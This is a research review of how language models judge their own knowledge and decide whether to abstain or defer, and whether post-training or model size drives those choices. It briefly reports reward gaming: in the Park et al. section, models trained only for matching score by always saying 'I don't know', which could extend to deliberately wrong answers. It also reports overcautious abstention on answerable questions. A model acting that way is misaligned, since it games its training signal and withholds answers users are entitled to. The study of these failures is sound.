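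Different tasks can't share questions, so comparing them requires similar accuracy and enough errors in each. Cacioli calculates that at least 35 errors are needed to establish that a model keeps more than 90% of its wrong answers, even if it keeps all of them in the test. A model that is right 95% of the time would need about 700 questions per task to make 35 errors.

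## Whether post-training or size better explains the differences between models

Some models in the Delegate Game hardly ever delegated, others delegated far too often, and they differed greatly in how closely their decisions to delegate matched their errors. These differences may come more from post-training than from size, which is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network. Post-training teaches a model how to respond to people, so it could easily instil a habit of answering or declining.

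That explanation could hold for how often models defer but not for how well their deferrals match their errors, or how much deferring improves their scores. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and it defers on ten, eight of which it would have missed. Further training then makes it defer on 40, 26 of which it would have missed. Its deferral rate has quadrupled, although it may rank the questions by confidence as before. With one point for each right answer, its score rises from 26 to 32 if wrong answers lose a point, but falls from 58 to 46 if they score zero.

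Size can also change how often a model defers without moving its threshold. A larger model usually knows more, so it should be confident about more questions and defer less.

Ackerman suggests only that post-training "may have a role", partly because models of similar ability behaved so differently. He also reports clearer self-knowledge in larger and more recent models, and he doubts that post-training is the full explanation. Models from many companies showed some self-knowledge, and they did as well on obscure facts, which developers are unlikely to have prepared them for. Success across companies is weak evidence against post-training, though, because most companies use similar methods. The obscure facts are better evidence, but training on other questions could still teach models to act on their confidence in general.

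### How often models defer

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four series of small open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of post-training. The models first learn to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour the better of two replies (preference optimization). Three of the series also have a third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

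The models answered 1,000 short factual questions. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one nothing and an abstention 0.75, so a model should have answered only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. Moon also asked each model beforehand whether it knew the answer, and used the probability the model gave to "yes" as its advance confidence. Each cell in the table gives the figure after supervised fine-tuning, then the figure for the final version. The scores are rescaled so that abstaining is worth zero, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three.

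| Model | Abstention rate | AUROC of advance confidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48% → 70% | 0.69 → 0.71 | −0.79 → −0.23 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% → 5% | 0.72 → 0.74 | −0.92 → −0.80 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% → 5% | 0.75 → 0.68 | −0.58 → −0.48 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% → 10% | 0.76 → 0.75 | −1.08 → −0.88 |

The final versions abstained on between 5% and 70% of the questions. They all have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain the difference. But the developers also pretrained them on different text, which could matter as much as post-training. OLMo 3 already abstained on 48% of the questions after fine-tuning, and no other series' abstention rate changed by more than five percentage points at any later stage.

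Comparing OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 partly tests whether post-training sets the abstention rate, because the two had almost the same post-training but different base models. Both abstained on 5% of the questions when the prompt included the scoring rule. But when Moon left out the rule and told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", OLMo 2 abstained on 81% of the questions and Tülu 3 on 23%.

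Adding the same line to the scoring rule raised the average abstention rate across all 12 versions from 20% to 91%, a bigger change than any training stage produced. A model's abstention rate therefore depends on the scoring rule, so there is no single rate for training or size to explain.

The counts also depend on what qualifies as an abstention. Moon used another language model to label the replies. In every series except OLMo 3, almost none of the replies it labeled as abstentions contained an explicit abstention in the first sentence. Counting only those that did would put these series close to zero.

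Size has no regular effect among Moon's larger models either. Under the basic scoring rule, OLMo 2 7B abstained on 6% of the questions and OLMo 2 32B on 36%, while OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B hardly differed (70% and 67%). Between 8 and 14 billion parameters, Qwen3's abstention rate rose from 6% to 17% under the basic rule but fell from 91% to 66% when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. The escalation thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured also differed widely within families. For example, GPT-5-nano was far more reluctant to act than the larger GPT-5-mini.

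*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared a much wider range of sizes. It measured how often 20 models abstained on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Averaged over 20 question sets, this rate barely differed between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Because the three belong to one family, comparing them comes fairly close to testing size alone. However, an average can hide opposing effects. Across models, those with higher accuracy tended to abstain more on incomplete school mathematics problems but less on questions about events after their training.

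Post-training made more difference than size. In Tülu 3 8B, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization raised abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question, although supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered it on problems with missing details. Reinforcement learning then lowered abstention overall. The results were consistent at 70 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B with versions of them trained to reason at length. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but still gave definite final answers. Size can't explain the drop, because it is the same within each pair. Some of the drop may come from the longer reasoning itself rather than from what the models learned in training, since a larger reasoning budget further reduced abstention on some question sets.

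These results are only indirect evidence about whether models decide to answer or defer before responding. One AbstentionBench question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. More knowledge wouldn't supply the answer, so a model can abstain correctly by noticing the missing weight, without judging its own chances of being right. AbstentionBench also counts a reply as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or adds caveats, even if these come only after a long attempt to answer.

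Other work on unanswerable questions also finds that training has large effects. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that larger models did not consistently abstain more reliably, and that a 3-billion-parameter model trained to abstain could compete with much larger ones. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), ten training updates on a single example brought Qwen3-4B to 86.6% overall accuracy on a mix of answerable and unanswerable problems and Qwen3-8B to 87.4%, so doubling the size made little difference. But Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 80.4% after four updates and then fell to 73.1% as it became too cautious, so size did affect how stable the gains were.

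There is also some evidence that size matters. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models on questions about a robot's surroundings. Larger models abstained more reliably within Qwen's vision-language families, but this did not hold across families. We would expect this result if size helps but differences in training are often large enough to hide its effect.

### How well deferrals match errors

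Barkan and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on discrimination before offering models the coding contracts. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of completing each of 1,140 Python tasks, and attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers again switched off hidden reasoning.

AUROC rose with capability only in the Claude family, where overconfidence also fell with each more capable model. If general capability improved discrimination by itself, AUROC should have risen in all three families. Most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models, so Claude's improvement may partly reflect catching up to them. Anthropic's post-training could explain the improvement, but successive Claude models may also differ in many other ways.

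Differences in accuracy also make these comparisons hard to interpret. A weak model may fail on every task that looks complicated, which makes its failures easy to predict, while a stronger model may fail only on tasks that are harder than they look. The stronger model could therefore have a lower AUROC even if it assesses its own abilities just as well.

In the Metacognitive Monitoring Battery, Cacioli compared withdrawal differences across three model sizes in each of three families. On the 90 items in the metacognition domain, the difference fell with size in Qwen (30.1, 21.8 and 11.2 points), rose in GPT-5.4 (17.1, 22.4 and 27.7) and stayed nearly flat in Gemma (18.3, 18.3 and 16.7).

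These figures, from the original April analysis, are evidence against a universal effect of size, but they are weak evidence about any one family. If a model missed 15 of the 90 items, each error would count for almost seven points, so three errors could account for Qwen's whole decline. Averaged over five domains, Qwen's decline disappears (29.5, 23.1 and 31.2), while Gemma drops from 21.0 at 12 billion parameters to 10.9 at 27 billion. The largest Qwen model is also specialized for programming, so it differs from the smaller ones in training as well as size.

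One comparison in the battery holds size fixed. The ordinary version of Qwen's 80B model has an average withdrawal difference of 29.5 points, while the version trained to reason at length has a difference of 1.5. That gap is larger than the one between the smallest and largest GPT-5.4 models. But the reasoning version kept nearly all its answers, so training may have lowered its threshold for keeping them without affecting its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The comparison also measures judgements models make after answering, rather than decisions about whether to answer.

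By contrast, Liu and colleagues find in their survey that existing work generally links larger size with better metacognition, whether researchers measure discrimination, the efficiency of confidence judgements or introspection. They warn that the evidence is limited because most of it comes from models with under 9 billion parameters or from large commercial models of undisclosed size, and because the studies use different tasks. Among models trained to reason, the smallest in a family sometimes discriminated best, although that result comes only from digit-manipulation tasks.

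Some of the better evidence for size comes from a 2022 Anthropic study by Kadavath and colleagues, in which larger models gave better-calibrated estimates of whether an answer was right. But better calibration doesn't guarantee that a model is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and training practices have changed a great deal since then.

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version isolates the effect of post-training better, because the two have the same size and initial training. Liu and colleagues describe such a comparison, which Cacioli made with Llama 3. The analysis used a ratio of discrimination to task performance, the same kind that Dai and Wang used. Discrimination and task performance were both nearly identical in the two versions. The ratio was slightly lower after instruction tuning, mainly on science questions. Post-training seems to have made little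 difference here, though one model family isn't enough to establish a general rule.

The comparison used confidence rather than deferral because a base model continues text and may not follow the rules of a game. If it failed to delegate, that could simply mean it didn't follow the instructions. Models may need some post-training before a test can measure their deferral.

Moon's results also suggest that ordinary post-training changes how confident a model is more than which questions it is confident about. The AUROC of advance confidence changed by at most 0.07 between fine-tuning and the final version, rising in two series and falling in two. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, preference optimization increased overconfidence in all four series, by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy barely changed. After Moon used temperature scaling to correct for the general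 rise in confidence, the AUROC was within 0.016 of its value before preference optimization.

Post-training can have a much larger effect on other signals. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same set of math problems. The first learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The second generated its own attempts and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each token, a method called on-policy distillation. The third used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

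The researchers then measured how strongly each model's probabilities favoured a few candidates for the first token of its reply, before any reasoning. They tested whether this predicted which problems the model would solve, counting a problem as solved if the model's most common answer over repeated attempts was correct. On MATH500, the largest of their four test sets, the AUROC was 0.613 for the original model, 0.580 after imitation, 0.734 after distillation and 0.255 after reinforcement learning.

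Size was constant, so training must have caused these differences. An AUROC of 0.255 is still informative, because it means the model was usually less confident on the problems it would solve than on those it would not. Reversing the scale gives 0.745, slightly better than distillation. Reinforcement learning seems to have reversed the signal. This would matter a lot to a system that deferred whenever confidence was low, but a few hundred labelled examples could correct the reversal. Li and colleagues did not let the models defer, so the experiment doesn't show whether any model would have used the signal.

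The two experiments used different signals, which may explain why one found almost no change in discrimination and the other found a complete reversal. On a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters are the model's probabilities for the answers. The first token of a long solution may be a stock opening such as "To" or "First", and training can change how much probability the model assigns to one opening without changing its ability to solve the problem.

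### How much deferring improves the score

All four of Moon's series scored better in their final versions than after fine-tuning, but every score was below zero, the score for always abstaining. OLMo 3 improved the most, from −0.79 to −0.23. Based on the table's figures, I estimate that after fine-tuning it was right on about 37% of the questions it answered. If it had answered only 30% of the questions at that accuracy, it would have scored about −0.46, so roughly 60% of the improvement came from answering less. The rest came from higher accuracy on the questions it answered, which rose to about 56%, either because it chose better which questions to answer or because it knew more.

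Size had a larger effect on the score in the OLMo 2 series. The score rose by only 0.12 between fine-tuning and the final 7B version, but the 32B model scored 0.33, 1.13 above the final 7B version. Larger models also scored better in the other two families where Moon tested two sizes. The score rose from −0.23 for OLMo 3 7B to about −0.06 for OLMo 3.1 32B, and from about −0.96 for Qwen3-8B to −0.50 for Qwen3-14B.

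A larger model gets more questions right, so it would score better even if it were no better at deferring. The fair comparison, as in the Delegate Game, is with the better of two fixed rules, here always answering and always abstaining. OLMo 2 32B beat always abstaining. It answered 64% of the questions and, judging by its score, got about 88% of those right. To match that score by always answering, it would also have had to answer about three-quarters of the declined questions correctly. That is unlikely, so deferring probably improved its score. By contrast, the 7B version would have scored higher by always abstaining. The two releases may differ in training as well as size, and Moon ran the 32B model at reduced numerical precision, but the comparison between them is still one of the clearer signs that size can matter.

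Newer models don't always gain more, though. In the Delegate Game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the better fixed rule on two question sets, but Anthropic's later Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 never did.

Wang compared three sizes of Llama in MIRROR and concluded that scale does not close the gap between knowledge and action. The main evidence is that accuracy rose as the models grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters, while the "MIRROR gap", a poor measure of self-knowledge, did not change. The rise in accuracy is reported in an appendix, but the main table shows almost none, with accuracy of 38.8%, 41.4% and 39.2% for the three sizes.

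The failure rates for weak domains in the same table are more relevant. They were 78.7% at 8 billion parameters, 55.0% at 70 billion and 61.3% at 405 billion. Llama 3.3, a later and more accurate 70B model, had almost the same rate as its predecessor, at 54.7%. The rate did not fall steadily with size or with the newer release, but this comparison is limited because the rate depends on both accuracy and willingness to defer, and each model has its own weak domains.

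### Why comparing released models can't settle the question

When a company releases a new model, it usually changes several things at once. Suppose an older model with 10 billion parameters has an AUROC of 0.62 and its successor, with 100 billion, has 0.72. The extra size could explain the whole rise, but so could better training text, a new method of post-training or any combination of these. Comparing more models from the same company may not separate these causes, because the later ones are often both larger and trained differently.

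Researchers can't even try to separate the effects of size and post-training for most commercial models, because the developers don't publish the size, the data or the details of post-training. GPT-5.4's results in the battery improved from nano to mini to the full model, and those names presumably reflect size. But OpenAI may also have trained the smaller versions differently, for example by having them imitate the larger one. Results on newer models therefore add to the known differences without showing what causes them.

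Researchers face less of this secrecy with open models, but the answer still depends on which models they include. Moon's 12 main versions range only from 3 to 8 billion parameters, so size could explain little of the variation among them, even if it matters over a wider range. A study that applied one post-training recipe to models from 1 to 400 billion parameters would have the opposite bias, because post-training would not vary. The claim that post-training explains more than size is therefore meaningful only for a stated range of sizes and set of training methods.

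### An experiment that varies both

To separate the two, researchers would train base models of several sizes on the same text, then apply each of several post-training recipes to every size. This is a crossed design, because every size appears with every recipe. Suppose it produced these results:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | defers on 10%, AUROC 0.62 | defers on 55%, AUROC 0.63 |
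| 70 billion parameters | defers on 8%, AUROC 0.72 | defers on 50%, AUROC 0.73 |

Post-training appears to explain more of the difference in how often these models defer. Switching from recipe A to recipe B raises the deferral rate by an average of 43.5 percentage points, while increasing the size lowers it by an average of 3.5. Size appears to explain more of the difference in how well the models discriminate, since the larger size adds 0.10 to the AUROC and recipe B adds only 0.01.

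The effects of size and post-training might also depend on each other. If recipe B raised the AUROC to 0.85 in the larger model but left it at 0.63 in the smaller one, neither size nor training alone would explain the difference. The larger model would have information about its own errors that it learned to use only through recipe B. The Qwen3 models trained on a single example may show a similar pattern, since the same training held up better in the larger ones.

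Each combination would need several training runs with different random seeds, or a chance difference between two runs could look like an effect of the recipe. The test should be decision-only, with reasoning switched off and a separate baseline test. Researchers would also need to try more than one wording, because one line greatly changed the abstention rates of Moon's models. They would need to vary the payoffs too, to see whether the threshold moves.

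The analysis should compare deferral rates at equal confidence, discrimination at similar accuracy, and each score with the better fixed rule. Otherwise, the larger models' greater knowledge could be mistaken for better judgement.

Training so many models from scratch would be expensive, but a rougher version is possible with existing models. Tülu 3 includes public checkpoints from each stage of post-training at 8 and 70 billion parameters, starting from the Llama 3.1 base models. Kirichenko and colleagues have used them to study unanswerable questions. Running the decision-only version of the Delegate Game on these checkpoints would show whether each stage changes prospective decisions in the same way at both sizes. This test would cover only one model family and one sequence of training stages, but it would hold constant most of what changes between commercial releases.

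## What models learn when they are trained to judge their own knowledge

Giving a single model further training can separate the effect of training from that of size, which comparing commercial models can't do. If the model defers differently afterwards, by more than the usual variation between runs, the training caused the change, because the size stayed the same. Such an experiment shows what training can do, but it can't show that training made GPT-5 so reluctant to delegate, for example, because OpenAI may not have used similar training.

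Training may teach a model a habit of deferring, self-knowledge, or a rule for reading the prompt. Suppose that before training, a model defers on 10% of the questions it would get right and 20% of those it would get wrong. If it learns a habit of deferring, both rates will rise, perhaps to 40% and 57%. Assuming its confidence follows bell curves of equal width, those figures mean that it distinguishes the two kinds of question as well as before but requires more confidence to answer. If it gains self-knowledge, the rates will move apart, perhaps to 10% and 60%, and stay apart on new subjects and with new wordings. If it learns a rule for reading the prompt, the rates will move apart only when the prompt contains the information the rule uses, such as an instruction to abstain or a figure for the model's accuracy.

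### Consistency and accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the training target for each was the probability the original model gave to the right option. As in the early Anthropic study by Kadavath and colleagues, an extra output gave the prediction as a single number. The training left the networks unable to answer questions, so they could predict the original models' accuracy but could not themselves answer or defer.

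Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on categories of question that the researchers had kept out of the training. Some of the rise may come from using the extra output instead of a stated percentage.

The predictions did not always follow accuracy, however. Suppose a model has to pick the capital of Australia from four cities, and it gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and Canberra and the others 0.01 each. It will give the same wrong answer almost every time. Its accuracy on this question is 0.01, but its consistency is high. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

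1 − H / log₂ M

where H is the entropy in bits and M is the number of options. Here the entropy is 0.24 bits, so the consistency is 0.88. If the model had given 0.97 to Canberra instead, its consistency would still be 0.88, but its accuracy would be 0.97. A predictor that tracks consistency can't tell these cases apart. On many questions this doesn't matter, because a competent model is usually right when it is consistent. Questions that a model consistently gets wrong show which of the two a predictor is following.

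Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on most medical subjects and tested it on three others: ophthalmology, physiology and skin. Its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below chance (25%), even though on many questions the model chose the same wrong option almost every time. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test was closer to the training, since it involved multiplying by a one-digit number and the training had included multiplying by larger numbers.

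The researchers tested every predictor on every set of questions to see which signal carries over to new domains. Predictors trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on academic and medical ones. Those trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency on every set. The less a test question resembled the training questions, the more closely the predictions tracked consistency.

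The order of learning fits this. On the academic and medical questions, the predictors learned early how consistent the model's answers were. They learned how accurate the model was on particular training questions only later, and what they learned then didn't carry over to the other subjects.

Yax and colleagues compare tracking accuracy to what an outside observer does after seeing a model's results on similar questions. They treat tracking consistency as a first-person ability, because the model reads out how concentrated its own beliefs are. That label needs a further test, since many models may answer the same questions inconsistently. If a predictor built on one model predicted a second model's consistency equally well, the signal would not be specific to the first. Either way, a model that deferred on this basis would defer on questions it answers inconsistently but keep giving consistent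 wrong answers, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

### Matching "do you know?" to the answer

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues trained models so that their replies to "Do you know the answer?" would match whether they answered correctly. The researchers asked for the answer in a separate prompt, so the model couldn't see it before replying. They used an evolution strategy, which makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters, scores each copy, and moves the original's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well.

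A copy earned one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no about whether it knew the answer matched the result. When the researchers rewarded only the match, the model scored easily by answering "I don't know" to every question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. With the extra point for a right answer, a model gains nothing by failing on purpose, but on hard questions it doesn't lose anything either. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right that says it doesn't know earns one point whether it tries to answer correctly or deliberately gives a wrong answer.

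Park and colleagues measured discrimination with d′, which compares how often a model says yes on questions it gets right with how often it does on questions it gets wrong. They converted each rate to a position on a standard bell curve and subtracted the second from the first. Rates of 69% and 31% give a d′ of about 1, as do rates of 84% and 50%. Saying yes more often doesn't by itself raise d′, so the measure is good for ruling out a mere habit of saying yes.

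Training on trivia raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 0.29 to 1.02 in the 3B model and from 0.64 to 0.94 in the 7B model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.94 and 0.95 without this training. The smallest Qwen model almost matched these much stronger models on this measure, although it answered only 42% of the questions correctly, compared with their 85% and 93%.

Much of the smallest model's gain came from using information it already had. Before training, the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.67. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63, but the model's replies reached a d′ of only 0.20. After training, the AUROC was 0.75, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.96, and the replies reached 0.93. In the 3B and 7B models, the replies were already close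 to what the probabilities allowed before training, so most of their gains came from probabilities that better separated right answers from wrong ones.

The improvement carried over to three other collections of factual questions, where d′ rose for all three model sizes, for example from 0.27 to 1.17 for the 3B model on FreebaseQA. d′ also rose on school science questions that take some reasoning, but to no more than 0.53 for any model.

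Park and colleagues also tested the models with a single prompt that allowed them to reply "I don't know", an option the training had never used. The 3B model's choices matched its knowledge 78% of the time after training, up from 60% before. That score does not correct for how often a model abstains, and the trained model also abstained on questions it could have answered correctly. Adding the option reduced the share of questions it got right from 51% to 41%, while the original model's share fell by less than half a percentage point. The training seems to have made the 3B model more willing to abstain as well as better at judging what it knows.

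These tests don't show whether the models learned about their own knowledge or about which trivia most models find hard, because obscure facts are hard in every collection. An experiment with invented facts better separates the two explanations. The researchers taught the 1.5B model half of a set of answers about fictional events, after which it got 52% of the set right. They then trained it to judge its knowledge using only ordinary trivia, and its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. General difficulty can't easily explain this rise, since no other model had learned those facts. Familiarity could still explain it if the names in the questions the model had learned didn't appear in the others.

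Other kinds of training improved the measures they targeted without improving d′ as much. Training the 1.5B model to state calibrated confidence cut its calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised d′ to only 0.43. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to answer within the limits of its knowledge and decline otherwise, raised the base model's score on R-Tuning's own measure from 15% to 93%, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. The yes-or-no question may have been a poor test of that model, because its training used a different format. Even so, good results on a trained form of abstention are weak evidence of self-knowledge in general. The evolution strategy isn't essential, though, since a common form of reinforcement learning raised d′ to 0.70 in the 1.5B model and 0.87 in the 3B model.

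### Rewards for abstaining

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tried to improve abstention indirectly, by training models to judge which of two worked solutions to the same mathematics problem was more trustworthy. They used about 70,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model, then gave the models ordinary training in mathematics. The idea was that a model that can recognize bad reasoning will also recognize it in its own work.

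They tested the results on AbstentionBench, whose unanswerable questions require a model to judge the question more than its own knowledge. The F1 scores below are high only if a model abstains on most of the questions that call for abstaining and on few others.

| Training of the 4B model | F1 with an instruction to abstain | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 72.5 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics, then rewards for abstaining | 74.9 | 62.3 |
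| Pairwise comparisons, then mathematics | 72.1 | 64.5 |
| Mathematics with about eight times as many worked examples | 73.3 | 67.0 |

The model trained with rewards for abstaining did much better when the prompt asked it to abstain, and Li and colleagues correctly conclude that its abstention depends largely on the prompt. The rewards didn't create this dependence, since the instruction improved performance by 13.9 points before that training and 12.6 points after it. The rewards therefore helped slightly more without the instruction than with it. At 14 billion parameters, they helped more with the instruction (3.5 points) than without it (1.7 points).

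The pairwise comparisons narrowed the gap to 7.6 points, which suggests that abstention depended less on an instruction to abstain. However, extra worked examples in mathematics did even better at this size. Without the instruction, the pairwise method beat them by only half a point at 8 billion parameters and two points at 14 billion. The comparisons may add some benefit in larger models, but much of the improvement could come from more fine-tuning.

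Li and colleagues also trained models directly on examples of abstaining, and these models seem to have learned something much more like a habit of abstaining. They had higher F1 scores than the models with pairwise training, but they refused many questions they could have answered. At 14 billion parameters, with the instruction to abstain, they got 68% of the answerable questions right, compared with 84% for the pairwise method.

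### Teaching models to weigh the costs

The open models that kept asking an expert at a guaranteed loss might have lacked only practice with the payoffs. You et al. tested this by fine-tuning three of them on 800 questions, with many combinations of expert accuracy and charges. They set the training targets by comparing the value of each offer with the model's own confidence, measured before training, so a model had to consider both the offer and the question.

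The main measure was regret, the expected points a model loses by not making the better choice. If a model has a 50% chance of being right and asking the expert is worth 0.7 points, answering alone has a regret of 0.2. Training reduced average regret by 59% to 87% on new questions, from at least 0.100 points per question to at most 0.041. When the models had to answer, their accuracy barely changed in most cases, so the gain came from better choices about when to ask.

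Yet the models became less consistent between offers of equal value after training. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Three offers are each worth 0.6 points: a free expert with 60% accuracy, one with 70% accuracy who charges 0.1 points, and one with 90% accuracy who charges 0.3 points. The model should turn down all three, so if it asks only the most accurate expert, its choices are inconsistent. The models were inconsistent in 5% to 10% of such groups before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

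Regret and inconsistency can move in opposite directions because a model that ignores the offer is perfectly consistent. Before training, the models responded very little to the offers. After training they responded more, but not always in proportion to an offer's value. The test offers were also only about 0.1 points better or worse than answering alone, so a small misjudgement could change the choice.

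One control suggests that much of the improvement required no understanding of the offers. You et al. trained Qwen3-4B with the offers shuffled, so that the terms in the prompt were unrelated to the target. Regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the same method used the correct terms. The model trained on shuffled offers almost never changed its choice when the terms changed, and it was inconsistent in less than 1% of the groups. It had apparently learned a better general policy on when to ask, and the correct terms accounted for the rest of the gain.

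The models only partly generalized what they learned about the terms to new situations. SmolLM3-3B's regret fell by about 0.2 points when the charge applied to answering rather than to asking, a case not covered in training. But its regret rose by 0.03 to 0.10 points when the charge for waiting was higher than in training.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju more explicitly taught a model a rule for reading the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written reasoning in which the model works out the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiplies it by how many times worse an error is than an escalation, and escalates if the result is above one. If accuracy is 80% and an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the result is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. After training on hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, the model chose correctly at least 98% of the time on each. It made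 no mistakes on film preferences, which the training had left out.

Without the hint, it made the right choice about 84% of the time on hotel bookings and loans. It still followed the same steps and did the arithmetic correctly, so it had learned how to use an estimate of its accuracy, but it hadn't learned how to make one and invented a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. This is more serious than the 84% suggests. The test used errors 2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50 times as bad as an escalation, so the model should answer only when its accuracy is above 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%, respectively. A made-up figure of 80% gives the right choice at five of these six ratios whenever the true accuracy is between 50% and 87.5%. At the remaining ratio, 4, the right choice depends on whether the true accuracy is above or below 75%, and the model chose correctly just 48% to 68% of the time.

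### Why most scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the well-known tests that score this way.

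Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions and can only guess at random on the rest. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, its expected score is 70, which ranks it above an equally capable model that abstains.

Kalai and colleagues propose that the most widely used benchmarks, not just special tests of hallucination, state a confidence target in the prompt. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its confidence is above t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is three points. Suppose two models each get 60 questions right, then one guesses on 40 more and the other abstains on them. The guessing model can expect 10 more right answers and 30 wrong ones, for a total of 60 + 10 − 90, or −20, while the abstaining model scores 60.

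Training need not produce the behaviour that, by this argument, earns the most points, but there is some evidence that it does. Li and colleagues trained their ordinary fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers in mathematics. After this training, when the prompt didn't ask for abstention, F1 scores on AbstentionBench fell by 1.2 to 2.6 points in the Qwen3 models and by 14.9 points in a small Llama model.

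Changing the reward for abstaining doesn't necessarily teach a model the matching confidence threshold for answering. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TruthRL, a training method that gives one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. They set the reward for abstaining at −0.5, 0 or 0.5, so the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. A model should therefore answer far fewer questions at the highest setting than at the lowest. But in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three settings.

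Another approach varies the confidence target in the prompt during training, so that one model learns to follow every target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that Wu and colleagues tried this and found that their model didn't learn to behave differently for different targets. The paper proposes a training method to fix this that doesn't need an outside rule to turn confidence into a decision.

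### Choosing abstentions outside the model

Zhang and colleagues favour keeping the decision outside the model. They first train the model only to answer correctly. A separate estimator then rates its confidence in each answer and withholds those below a threshold, which a user can change at any time. Because the estimator judges answers after the model has produced them, this method saves none of the computation needed to answer, but it also doesn't require the model to predict whether it will be right.

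To compare this fairly with training a model to abstain, they set the threshold so that both answered the same share of questions. They then separated improvements in answering from improvements in abstaining:

errors afterwards = errors before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and two methods each answer 60. The first leaves the answers unchanged and withholds 40, of which 34 were wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 60 answers, or 27%. The second also withholds 34 questions that the original model got wrong, but among the 60 it answers, its training has corrected four more than it has made wrong. It therefore makes 12 errors, or 20%. This lower error rate could be mistaken for better abstention, although it comes entirely from better answers.

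Zhang and colleagues found roughly this with TruthRL, where learning to abstain gave the model no advantage over a good estimator in choosing which questions to leave out. On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL abstained on were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for an outside estimator that used only the probabilities of the words in the answer, but 84.6% for semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning.

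The outside approach did even better when the model was first trained for accuracy. With a probe of the model's activations as the estimator, the approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, where the difference was 5 points. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. The outside approach's average advantage over two other methods of training models to abstain was 8.1 and 9.4 points.

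Accuracy training often made Llama 3.1 8B's own confidence signals, including semantic entropy, less informative. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after the training, using answers they had marked right or wrong.

Neither estimator catches every confident error. Semantic entropy measures consistency, so it would pass the wrong answer "Sydney" if the model gave it every time. A probe can learn to catch such errors on questions like those used to train it. But if it behaves like the predictors that Yax and colleagues trained, it will rely on consistency instead in a new domain, and it will need more marked answers from that domain to catch confident errors there.
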